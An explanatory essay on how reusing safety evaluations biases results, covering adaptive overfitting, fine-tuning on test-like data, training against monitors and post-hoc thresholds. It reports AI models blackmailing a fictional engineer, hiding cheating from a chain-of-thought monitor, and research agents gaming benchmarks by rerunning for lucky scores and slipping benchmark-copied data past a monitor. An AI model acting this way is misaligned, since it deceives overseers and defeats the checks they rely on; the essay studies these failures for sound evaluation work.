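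The proof counts how many different models the feedback could lead to, as in the 501^19 calculation. Each published improvement must exceed the margin, so the number of improvements is limited. With a suitable margin, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The Ladder avoids the n² limit because it guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far, not of every submission's score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the method and improved the rate to about 1/n^0.4.

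A practical version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. Suppose the best version of a model fails 14 of 500 safety prompts and a new one fails 10, and their outcomes differ on 12 prompts. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 prompts, so the new version's lead of four is enough for the Ladder to publish its score, but a lead of three would not be. Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic, since adaptive choices can invalidate it. The test also uses a normal approximation that works only if the error rate is not too close to zero, and developers want safety failure rates to be close to zero.

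Running 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality through the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's, with a few small swaps in the top ten. This shows that the method does little harm to honest participants. The competition had little overfitting, however, so the test doesn't show how well the method prevents it.

The Ladder is weaker if one person can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A similar problem would arise if several teams in one company each got their own feedback from the same 500 prompts and then shared what they had learned.

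In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) describe a method that reveals even less. The analyst learns only whether each attempt passed, and stops after one or a few passes. If the analyst stops at the first pass, every earlier attempt must have failed. Provided nothing else about the holdout set leaks, the attempts are then effectively a list fixed in advance, even though the analyst makes them up along the way.

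The usual correction for a fixed list then works. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 2% or more. With a single attempt, a model can pass with at most four failures in 500 tests. The limit falls to two failures with up to ten attempts, and to one with up to 20. A pass does not give the developer a failure rate to publish, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another holdout set to estimate one.

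The table applies the same counting argument to 20 runs on 500 prompts. In this example, the Ladder starts from a preset mark of 14 failures and publishes only reductions of at least four.

| What the developer learns after each run | Models that could arise | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 20 runs are finished | 20 | 8 points |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 8 points |
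| The Ladder's best score so far | about 82,000 | 12 points |
| The exact score | about 2 × 10^51 | 35 points |

The margins are upper bounds and much too wide for real use, but they show how much of the theoretical danger comes from the detail in the feedback.

### What happened to real benchmarks

Two large studies from 2019 found that heavy reuse had done much less damage than the theory allows. Earlier in the 2010s, many researchers expected to find that it had ruined the field's main benchmarks, and Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting.

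In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after almost a decade of intensive use. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and tested models from across the decade. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

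A drop like this can come from chance, from reuse, or from a difference between the old and new images. Chance could explain only about one point on ImageNet, where the new test had 10,000 images. To tell the other two causes apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Reuse should have made newer models lose more, since researchers had had longer to adapt them to the old images, but newer models lost less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

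This is good evidence against serious overfitting, but it depends on measuring losses in points of accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8. An older method went from 85.6% to 73.1%, and its error rate rose by a factor of only 1.9. These results show that a very low error rate can nearly triple on a careful reconstruction of the same test, even when the ranking of models hardly changes. They do not show that reuse caused the increase, because harder images could easily produce this pattern too.

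Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison, because it usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, whose results are hidden until the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analysed 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They found little or no overfitting overall, and even among the best submissions the possible effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. They suggest that differences between data sources may be a bigger problem than reuse, and question whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

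Several things could explain why results in practice were so much better than the theoretical worst case. Blum and Hardt note that analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder. Having many classes, as ImageNet does, may also help, since Feldman and colleagues prove that the worst-case bias is smaller with many classes than with two.

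Roelofs and colleagues also cite work on the similarity between models. If two models have different outcomes on a share d of n cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most √(d/n). Two image classifiers with different outcomes on 5% of 10,000 images can therefore be expected to differ in score by only about 0.2 points through luck. As with the correlated candidates in the previous section, luck that the models share doesn't affect which one a search selects.

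Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote several of these papers, argues that model rankings replicate surprisingly well but scores do not, even on similar datasets. He makes this argument in an essay about his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In one test, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, deliberately unlike ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

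Hardt does not extend this reassurance to language models. They train on large parts of the internet, so one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another, and can score higher even if it is worse. Benchmarks for language models also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models, which should not happen if their order depends only on how good they are.

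### Why safety teams should expect less protection

The 2019 evidence is most relevant to a developer who has thousands of test cases, sees only overall scores, and mainly wants to know which version is better. A developer running a safety evaluation may meet none of these conditions.

Size is the most obvious difference. Roelofs and colleagues list the public test set size for 32 competitions scored on accuracy, and about half of those sets had more than 3,000 cases. Only six had 500 or fewer, and at least two of those six competitions were outliers with unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Roelofs and colleagues name very small test sets as one of the main causes of such gaps. Many jailbreaking datasets are about as small as the test sets in those outlier competitions.

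Absolute scores also matter more in safety evaluation than in image recognition. A bias of one percentage point can make a 2% failure rate look like 1%, and a stable ranking of models would not reveal the error.

Similarity between versions offers less protection than it seems to. In the first section's example, candidate D failed nine of 500 prompts. If engineers fix all nine failures and change nothing else, the old and new versions still agree on 98.2% of the prompts. They are almost the same model by the standards of image classifiers, but the 1.8% of prompts on which they differ contains every failure the evaluation found.

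The largest difference is that safety engineers normally read the failures. A Kaggle participant sees one number after each submission, but an engineer can see which prompts failed and what the model wrote. A 500-prompt test has 501 possible scores, but there are about 5 × 10^18 possible sets of nine failed prompts. In the counting argument, showing engineers which nine prompts failed weakens the guarantee about as much as giving them seven exact scores, without counting what they learn from the replies.

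The team also knows the right answers, since the correct response to a plainly harmful request is a refusal. In the random-guess attack, the participant needs hundreds of submissions to work out hidden labels from the scores. The team has no labels to work out, so a narrow enough fix could bring the score to zero in one round while leaving the true failure rate almost unchanged.

Rerunning a safety evaluation does not always bias its results badly. A team that looks only at total scores, makes a handful of comparisons and ignores small improvements is working under conditions close to those in which Kaggle participants introduced little bias. Two teams that each run an evaluation 20 times can end up with very different amounts of bias, depending on what they looked at between runs.

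A developer could measure the effect directly by copying Kaggle's design. It would split the prompts at random, let engineers see results from only one half during development, and compare the two failure rates at the end. Because the split is random, a gap could not come from one half being systematically harder. The comparison would again need many prompts. With 250 in each half and a failure rate of about 2%, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 percentage points, so the comparison would miss most gaps smaller than the failure rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 percentage points would take about 1,600 prompts in each half.

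## Fine-tuning on the evaluation or on material like it

A developer who chooses between versions of a model can only find improvements that one of them already has. To make a model safer, the developer usually has to train it further, and evaluation results are an obvious guide to what to train on. The more detail from those results the developer uses in training, the more easily the model can improve on the test cases without improving elsewhere.

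### From a data mix to a reward

An evaluation influences fine-tuning least when the developer uses it only to choose a data mix. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one model on ten mixtures of safety examples and keeps the version with the fewest failures on 500 prompts. Some of the winner's lead will be luck, as with finished candidates, and some may be real but limited to certain kinds of prompts. If 60 of the 500 prompts wrap a harmful request in a fictional story, a mixture with plenty of fiction will do well. The improvement would also appear on new prompts from the same source, because they would contain just as many stories. But real users may rarely write stories, in which case the failure rate in deployment would barely change.

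A developer who writes new training data to fix observed failures passes much more information from the evaluation to the model. Engineers read the failed prompts, guess what they have in common and write examples of good responses. If the guess is too narrow, the model learns to handle those prompts and little else. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "whack-a-mole" for a secretive version of this, in which a developer watches for specific embarrassing failures and fine-tunes them away without changing the model's version number. The evidence that companies do this is anecdotal, such as jailbreaks that stop working sooner than the release schedule would explain.

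Training on near-copies of the test scenarios, which keep the structure but change the names and details, is more direct still. Leech and colleagues distinguish "dirty paraphrases", test items that someone deliberately rewords and trains on, from "semantic duplicates", near-identical items that end up in both the training and test sets, possibly by accident. A search for matching text will miss a good paraphrase. A model trained this way can learn the outline of a scenario and the right response to it. For example, it might learn never to use a compromising email as leverage, but still falsify a record when that would serve its goal.

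The strongest form of fine-tuning on an evaluation uses its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model generates replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Over thousands of repetitions, this reinforces whatever raises the score, including harmful replies that the grader mistakes for safe ones. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay about which measures to train on, describes an OpenAI experiment of this kind on coding tasks. The reward depended partly on a monitor that looked for signs of cheating in the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its chain of thought.

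### Patching a failure and rerunning the test

When engineers fine-tuned candidate D on harmful requests in fictional stories, its failures on the same 500 prompts fell from nine to three. The rerun could not show whether the fine-tuning helped in general or only on stories like the six that D had failed.

New prompts could. If the patch was narrow, 500 new prompts from the same source should produce about nine failures, and if it was general, about three. A result of five or fewer would have a 12% chance in the first case and a 92% chance in the second. (This takes D's original score at face value, although selection probably made it a little too low.)

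A smaller test aimed at the patch would work even better. D failed six of the 60 story prompts, or 10%. If a narrow patch has left that rate unchanged for new stories, the chance of 50 new story prompts producing no failures is 0.9^50, about 0.5%. A result with no failures would therefore be good evidence that the patch works on stories, provided the new prompts don't just imitate the training examples. It would not be evidence about the other three failures, or about harmful requests disguised in other ways.

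Rerunning the old prompts is still worthwhile. If all six story failures remained, the team would know that the training had not worked, and new failures among the other 491 prompts would show that it had broken something. Software engineers rerun old tests for the same reasons. But a good result shows little more than that the training fixed the six known failures.

It may not even show that if engineers rerun only the failures. Suppose D gives a harmful reply to each of the nine failed prompts one time in ten, and happened to do so on all nine in the first run. Without the patch, about eight of the nine would pass on a second run. To check the patch fairly, engineers have to run the old and new versions several times on the same prompts.

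### "Teaching Claude Why"

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compare training on near-copies of an evaluation with training on less similar data. They wanted to stop a behaviour they call agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something seriously harmful to protect itself or reach a goal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional engineer in up to 96% of runs of one scenario, according to the company's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

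Kutasov and colleagues measured the behaviour with three sets of scenarios that give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. One set tests for blackmail, one for sabotage of research and one for framing someone for a crime. They report the average failure rate across the three. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios and so could not have included text about them.

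They began with what they call training against the eval. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios structured like those in the evaluation, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, or word fragments) in which the AI had declined to act unethically, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The failure rate fell only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test.

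Better responses made a much larger difference. Kutasov and colleagues generated new ones by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, then deleted the instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts still declined to misbehave, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

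They then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of much less similar data. In this "difficult advice" dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faces the ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The quality of the answers was crucial here too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the failure rate was 19%.

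The large scenario-like dataset and the advice dataset look equally good on the three evaluations alone. Their results differed on an automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour and resembles neither dataset. The scenario-like data did not reduce misalignment on that assessment, and the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour among the experimental models compared. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near-copies of an evaluation is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

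Two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on data resembling the evaluation scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from that data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Haiku 4.5 got its score on scenarios very similar to its training data. The later models' scores are better evidence because those models did not train on near-copies of the scenarios, although their developers chose the training methods partly by these evaluations.

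Kutasov and colleagues also tried material that did not resemble the test. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, versions that started out better aligned kept their lead through further reinforcement learning, though only on tasks that targeted harmlessness. A rate of 19% is worse than 1%, but the improvement is harder to explain as the model learning the test.

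All these results, including those from the held-out assessment, come from the developer itself, and other companies' models may respond differently. Kutasov and colleagues caution that a rate of 0% on their current evaluations does not guarantee safety in every situation. They also defend training directly on the test distribution for some narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak. A narrow fix may be enough to block one known attack. Such training becomes a problem when the evaluation is supposed to represent a much broader failing, as they believe the blackmail scenario does.

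Later work gives a little more reason for caution. After Anthropic reported progress on the original scenarios, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new ones in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and still found misaligned behaviour in newer models from several companies, including Anthropic. They searched deliberately for failures, adapted some scenarios to particular models and ran each model only 20 times per scenario. Such a search might well find failures in any model, so it cannot show whether the earlier training was too narrow. It does show that other failures remained despite good results on the original scenarios.

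### Many datasets, one set of evaluations

Kutasov and colleagues describe iterating through many dataset variants as one of the most important parts of their work. They list eight instructions for generating responses, plus a version with none, and they also varied the filters, the size of the datasets and the steps used to write them. They compared these datasets on the same three evaluations, so the best results were selected from many.

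Luck cannot explain most of the improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 equally useless datasets each produced a model with a true failure rate of 22%, and that each model was tested with 300 runs. The lowest score would average between 17% and 18%, far above 3%. Luck matters more when comparing the best datasets. If 20 of them all had a true rate of 3%, the lowest score would average about 1.3%. The results are therefore strong evidence that good responses helped a great deal, but weaker evidence that a dataset scoring 1% is better than one scoring 3%.

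A dataset that works mainly on the tested scenarios is a bigger worry than one that scores well by luck. Some datasets may reduce blackmail, sabotage and framing while doing little about other misconduct, and choosing by these three evaluations favours those datasets. More runs of the same scenarios would not reveal the problem, because the low rates would be real and the runs would still cover only three kinds of situation.

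Kutasov and colleagues call the agentic misalignment evaluation held out, meaning that it is unlike the rest of their training data. By the stricter definition used here, it stopped being held out once it influenced the choice of dataset. It also influenced the writing of the advice data. They began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They chose Sonnet 4 to write the prompts partly because Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment.

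Like a patch, the advice data were a response to an observed failure, but the engineers used them to correct a general fault in the model's reasoning rather than its behaviour in one kind of scene. The best evidence that this worked is that training on the advice data gave better results on the wider assessment than training on the near-copies. That result is still subject to the selection problem if the engineers also used the assessment to help choose the dataset.

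### Making the score the target

Optimizing directly for an evaluation score can produce improvements that carry over, at least when the score combines several different evaluations. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. An agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. This was rapid adaptive reuse, because the scores guided the choice of the next method. Each winning method was selected from roughly 150 that had been scored.

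Each agent had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks covered three ways of disguising a harmful request. The overall score was a geometric mean, which drops to zero if a model fails to improve on any benchmark. The agents never saw the test items, and a monitor rejected training data taken from those items.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they treated it as validation data and kept a separate audit for the final test. In the audit, an AI interviewer invents new scenarios and talks with the model. The chosen methods again did better than the untrained models in nearly every comparison. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

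These results suggest that optimising a score does not always ruin it. The variety of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference from the results with Anthropic's near-copies, since a trick that works on one benchmark is less likely to work on five. Restricting what the agents could see of the tests should also have helped. But beating an untrained model is a low bar and doesn't show how much of the original gain survived. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that selection made the winning scores too high on average. They work on the same Anthropic research blog, so their study is not an outside check on the company's methods.

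The experiment also provides little evidence about rare failures, because Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 90%, to leave room for improvement. A safety benchmark on which the model failed 2% of prompts would have been excluded. The training also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The pass/fail check on capabilities mostly missed this because it rejected a method only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points.

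Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving the model. A second monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model hoping for a lucky result, and one such rerun reached the top three for its failure. In ten of the 39, the agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the first monitor.

### Discarding models and training against the detector

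A developer with a test for misalignment can train models to pass it, or keep it out of training and discard the models that fail. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes up Matt MacDermott's argument that these approaches are very different and need not spoil the test equally, even though both use it to get a model that passes.

He imagines a developer with a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that has the aims its developers intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model that fails will produce one that passes but is still misaligned. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 models.

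| | Aligned models | Misaligned models | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Models that pass, with the test kept out of training | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Models that pass after training against the test | about 100 | about 900 | about 10% |

Discarding models that fail the test raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 10% to 50%, and takes between five and six training runs on average. The test stays as accurate as it was before because the developer draws models at random until one passes. Training against the test, however, changes the models. If the easiest change is one that gets a misaligned model past the test, almost every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will stay at about 10%. MacDermott presents this as a probable outcome rather than a calculated one, since nobody can be sure which path training will take.

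He compares this to giving a prize to someone who speaks French, tested by asking them to translate one sentence. A stranger who can translate it when asked on the street probably speaks French. But if a poster announces the sentence and the prize in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

MacDermott acknowledges that real development is seldom a series of random draws. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they often want the best score, not just a pass. This brings back the adaptive problem, though he thinks such a search is still much closer to random drawing than to training on the test. *Teaching Claude Why* falls somewhere between his two cases. It used the scenarios to choose among training datasets, some of which contained close imitations of the same scenarios.

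Another reply is that the ideas may not succeed or fail independently. They come from the same research community and often differ only in detail, so they may mostly work or mostly fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%, because the first failure was evidence that none of the ideas works. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes will always get a pass eventually, so the overall chance of an aligned model is 10%, the same as with no test.

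The truth is probably less extreme, and testing helps whenever some ideas work and others do not. But the calculation is a reason to count the discarded models, because a passing score on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score on the first if all ten attempts were variations on one idea.

Selection also helps less when few models are aligned. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely as a misaligned one to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%. Using several tests can help if their errors are independent. With MacDermott's original numbers, a model that passes two independent tests has a 90% chance of being aligned, but the developer would need about 11 training runs to find one. A company that can afford only two runs has a one-in-three chance of getting a model that passes even one test.

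The most important objection is that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice, because it may make more models aligned as well as making the test less informative. Bayes' rule puts both effects in one formula:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In MacDermott's example, selection turns 1-to-9 odds that a model is aligned into even odds, because aligned models are nine times as likely to pass. If training makes every model pass, passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and training beats selection only if it leaves more than half of all models aligned. If the test still partly separates the two groups after training, with 90% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones passing, training matches selection when it leaves a quarter of all models aligned.

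Whether training on a safety test can make a model aligned depends on the test and on when the developer trains on it. Early training on good behaviour might shape a model's aims before it can game the test, whereas a capable model with settled aims might learn only to look good. MacDermott's assumption that misaligned models can easily learn to pass is less decisive than it seems, because it doesn't address how easily the same training could make them aligned.

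*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cautiously favours training on some measures. All alignment training relies on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, such as human ratings or example responses, so developers cannot avoid training on imperfect measures altogether. But a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it was not used in training, so each one a developer trains on leaves one fewer for checking the result. Keeping a measure out of training may not fully protect it either, since a small 2026 experiment found that training a model against one detector can weaken another that was held out.

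## Setting thresholds after seeing the results

A developer can improve a model's results without changing the model by choosing a different threshold. The threshold may be a cut-off, the level at which a classifier or monitor flags a single reply, or a pass mark, the score a model must reach before release. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the results makes the reported error rate too low, by an amount that is often easy to calculate. If the developer chooses a pass mark after seeing the results, the score stays the same but the meaning of a pass changes.

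### A cut-off with no misses

Suppose a classifier scores every reply between 0 and 1, with higher scores for replies that look more harmful, and blocks any reply that scores at or above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the developer scores 200 replies known to be harmful and finds that the lowest score is 0.31. With the cut-off at 0.31, the classifier blocks all 200, so the observed miss rate is 0.

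The next harmful reply could still score below 0.31. If it comes from the same source as the other 200, each of the 201 replies is equally likely to have the lowest score (ignoring ties). The classifier misses the new reply only if that reply scores lowest, so the chance of a miss is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

That figure is an average over many possible sets of 200 replies, and an unlucky set would produce a worse cut-off. Some level on the scale has 1.5% of all harmful replies below it. The true miss rate exceeds 1.5% only if all 200 replies scored above that level, which has a probability of 0.985^200, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is therefore about 1.5%.

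The rule of three gives the same bound for 200 cases without a failure, although it normally requires that the cases did not influence the system. The bound still holds here because the argument refers to one fixed level on a single scale, and that level does not depend on the 200 cases.

When there are few harmful cases, the true miss rate can be much higher than the observed one. The team that adjusted its cut-off to catch candidate D's last three failures also had an observed miss rate of 0. With three cases, the expected true miss rate is 1/4 and the 95% upper bound is 63%, even if those three replies are typical of the harmful replies still to come.

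The bias hardly matters when a single cut-off is set using thousands of harmful cases. A cut-off placed just low enough to miss only m of n harmful cases has an expected true miss rate of (m + 1)/(n + 1). If it misses 100 of 10,000, the observed miss rate is 1.00% and the expected true rate is 1.01%. Only harmful cases count towards n, so n is 20 for a set of 10,000 conversations with 20 harmful replies.

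Tuning several cut-offs together is riskier than tuning one. Suppose the developer sorts the same 200 replies into ten categories of harm, 20 in each, and sets a separate cut-off at the lowest score in each category. The observed miss rate is again 0, but the expected true rate is 1/21, or 4.8%, nearly ten times as high as with one cut-off. The number of ways to divide the replies grows even faster if the developer combines different classifiers. One cut-off can divide 200 replies in 201 ways, while three cut-offs on three different scores can divide them in up to 201^3, or about 8 million.

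The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies that the classifier blocks, doesn't necessarily have the same bias. If the developer sets the cut-off using only harmful replies, a separate sample of harmless replies gives an unbiased estimate of the rate. The estimate becomes biased if someone raises the cut-off after seeing too many false alarms in that sample.

### Three procedures that remain valid

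The most familiar remedy is to set the cut-off on a separate calibration set, just as researchers keep validation data apart from test data. The developer might split the 200 harmful replies at random, set the cut-off at the lowest score in the first 100 and then count misses in the second 100. Half the time there will be no misses, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the miss rate. For a single cut-off, splitting the replies wastes data, since using all 200 for both purposes gave a bound of 1.5%. But with the split, the measurement stays valid even after a long search over ten categories and three classifiers.

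A second procedure draws a confidence band that holds for every cut-off at once. The developer plots the observed miss rate at each possible cut-off, then adds a margin above and below the whole curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about such curves, gives the margin as

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the permitted chance that the true curve leaves the band anywhere. For 200 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 9.6 percentage points on each side. The developer can then study the curve, pick any cut-off for any reason and read off an upper limit. For the cut-off with no observed misses, that limit is 9.6%, far above the 1.5% from the direct calculation, because the band has the same width everywhere and ignores how rare misses are near the bottom of the scale. A margin of one point would take about 18,400 harmful cases.

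Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of a cut-off into a series of hypothesis tests. Applied to the classifier, their method has four steps:

1. Before looking at the calibration results, the developer fixes the highest tolerable miss rate (say 5%), the permitted chance of error (also 5%) and a list of cut-offs to consider (say 20).
2. For each cut-off, the developer tests the hypothesis that its true miss rate is above 5%. The p-value is the chance of so few misses if the true rate were 5%.
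3. The developer keeps the cut-offs whose p-values are small enough after a correction for testing many at once.
4. The developer picks any cut-off that remains.

With the Bonferroni correction, each cut-off is tested at the 0.25% level and passes only if it has at most two misses in 200. Fixed-sequence testing allows up to four. The developer starts with the most cautious cut-off, tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first that fails. This procedure can accept an unacceptable cut-off only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The order must not depend on the calibration data, but cut-offs have a natural order from cautious to permissive.

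The guarantee covers all the surviving cut-offs together, so the developer can choose the one with the fewest false alarms, even if those are counted on the same data. The method also handles several cut-offs and several error rates by treating each combination as one item on the list. Sometimes no cut-off survives. For example, if the tolerable miss rate is 1%, 200 cases are too few to certify any cut-off, because one with a true miss rate of 1% would still have a 13% chance of producing no misses.

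Conformal risk control is a closely related method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

(n × observed average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the tolerable average loss and B is the largest loss that one case can cause. For misses B is 1, so the rule in effect adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary case. With 200 harmful replies and α at 5%, the developer can accept nine misses, since 10/201 is just under 5%.

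The nine misses are acceptable only because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. About 45% of those sets would give the developer a cut-off with a true miss rate above 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation when they used 1,000 medical images to set a classifier to overlook, on average, at most 10% of the polyp tissue in an image. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of polyp tissue overlooked in the remaining images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

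| Procedure, for 200 harmful cases and a 5% limit | Misses allowed | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Band for all cut-offs | none (the margin alone exceeds 5%) | 95% confidence |
| Learn then Test, 20 cut-offs with Bonferroni | 2 | 95% confidence |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | 4 | 95% confidence |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | on average only |

Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss on any case. A loss that counts only misses meets this condition, but one that also counts false alarms does not. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Learn then Test does not need the condition. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) finds that the original rule for conformal risk control can leave part of the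 permitted error unused, and gives a procedure that uses it.

All these procedures assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Learn then Test requires cases drawn independently from one source. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. Near-copies among the 200 replies violate independence, and training the classifier on those replies violates both independence and exchangeability.

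Attackers are a harder problem, because they look for what the classifier misses. If it misses 0.5% of harmful replies and a user tries 100 independent variations of a request, there is a 39% chance that at least one harmful reply gets through. A user who learns from each blocked attempt may do better still. Even with a perfectly set cut-off, the developer can't tell much from the calibration data about how often such a user will succeed.

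### What a pass means after the pass mark has moved

A pass mark applies to the model as a whole, and moving it does not bias the score. If a model fails 14 of 500 fresh prompts, its score is a 2.8% failure rate whether the pass mark is 2% or 3%. A developer that publishes the score with a 95% upper bound lets readers apply their own pass marks, because the bound is valid whichever mark they choose.

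Passing a safety evaluation is informative only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. Suppose the pass mark is a 2% failure rate and a model's true rate is 3%. The model has a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer would have relaxed the mark to 3% after seeing a score between 2% and 3%, the chance of passing is 57%. If the developer would have accepted any mark the model met, every model would pass.

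These probabilities depend on what the developer would have done with other results, which a reader of a system card cannot see. A developer who sets a limit of 3% after seeing a result of 2.8% may have good reasons, and might have chosen 3% anyway. Writing down or preregistering the limit before the evaluation removes the doubt about whether the result influenced it.

A developer can also reach a pass by changing how the test works. With the pass mark kept at 2%, the model with 14 failures could pass in either of these ways:

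- **A new metric.** The developer runs each prompt three times and counts a failure only if at least two replies are harmful. A prompt that gets a harmful reply one time in ten would count as a failure 27% of the time if any harmful reply is enough, but only 2.8% of the time under the majority rule.
- **A new exclusion rule.** Reviewers decide that five of the 14 failed prompts were ambiguous and remove them. The score becomes 9 out of 495, or 1.8%. Had they applied the same rule to all 500 prompts and removed the same share of the successes, the score would have stayed at 2.8%.

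Either change might be an improvement. Some prompts are ambiguous, and engineers often discover them by checking failures. The problem with the exclusion rule is that nobody checked the 486 successes. Some of those might also involve ambiguous prompts, or harmful replies that the grader missed.

A developer can also choose the confidence level after seeing the results. Suppose the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, rather than the measured rate, must be below 4%. With 14 failures in 500, the model fails at the 95% level, where the bound is 4.3%, but passes at the 80% level, where it is 3.6%. A reader of the 80% result would need to know that the developer had accepted a one-in-five chance of the bound being too low.

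### Significance levels chosen from the data

Raising the permitted chance of error to rescue a failing model is an obvious problem. Lowering it after a very good result is a less obvious one, but it can also break the guarantee. Suppose a developer would pass a model at the 5% significance level, and the p-value turns out to be 0.8%. Reporting that the model passed at the 1% level would overstate the guarantee. The developer would also have passed a model with a p-value of 3%, so the rule in use still lets through up to 5% of models at the limit.

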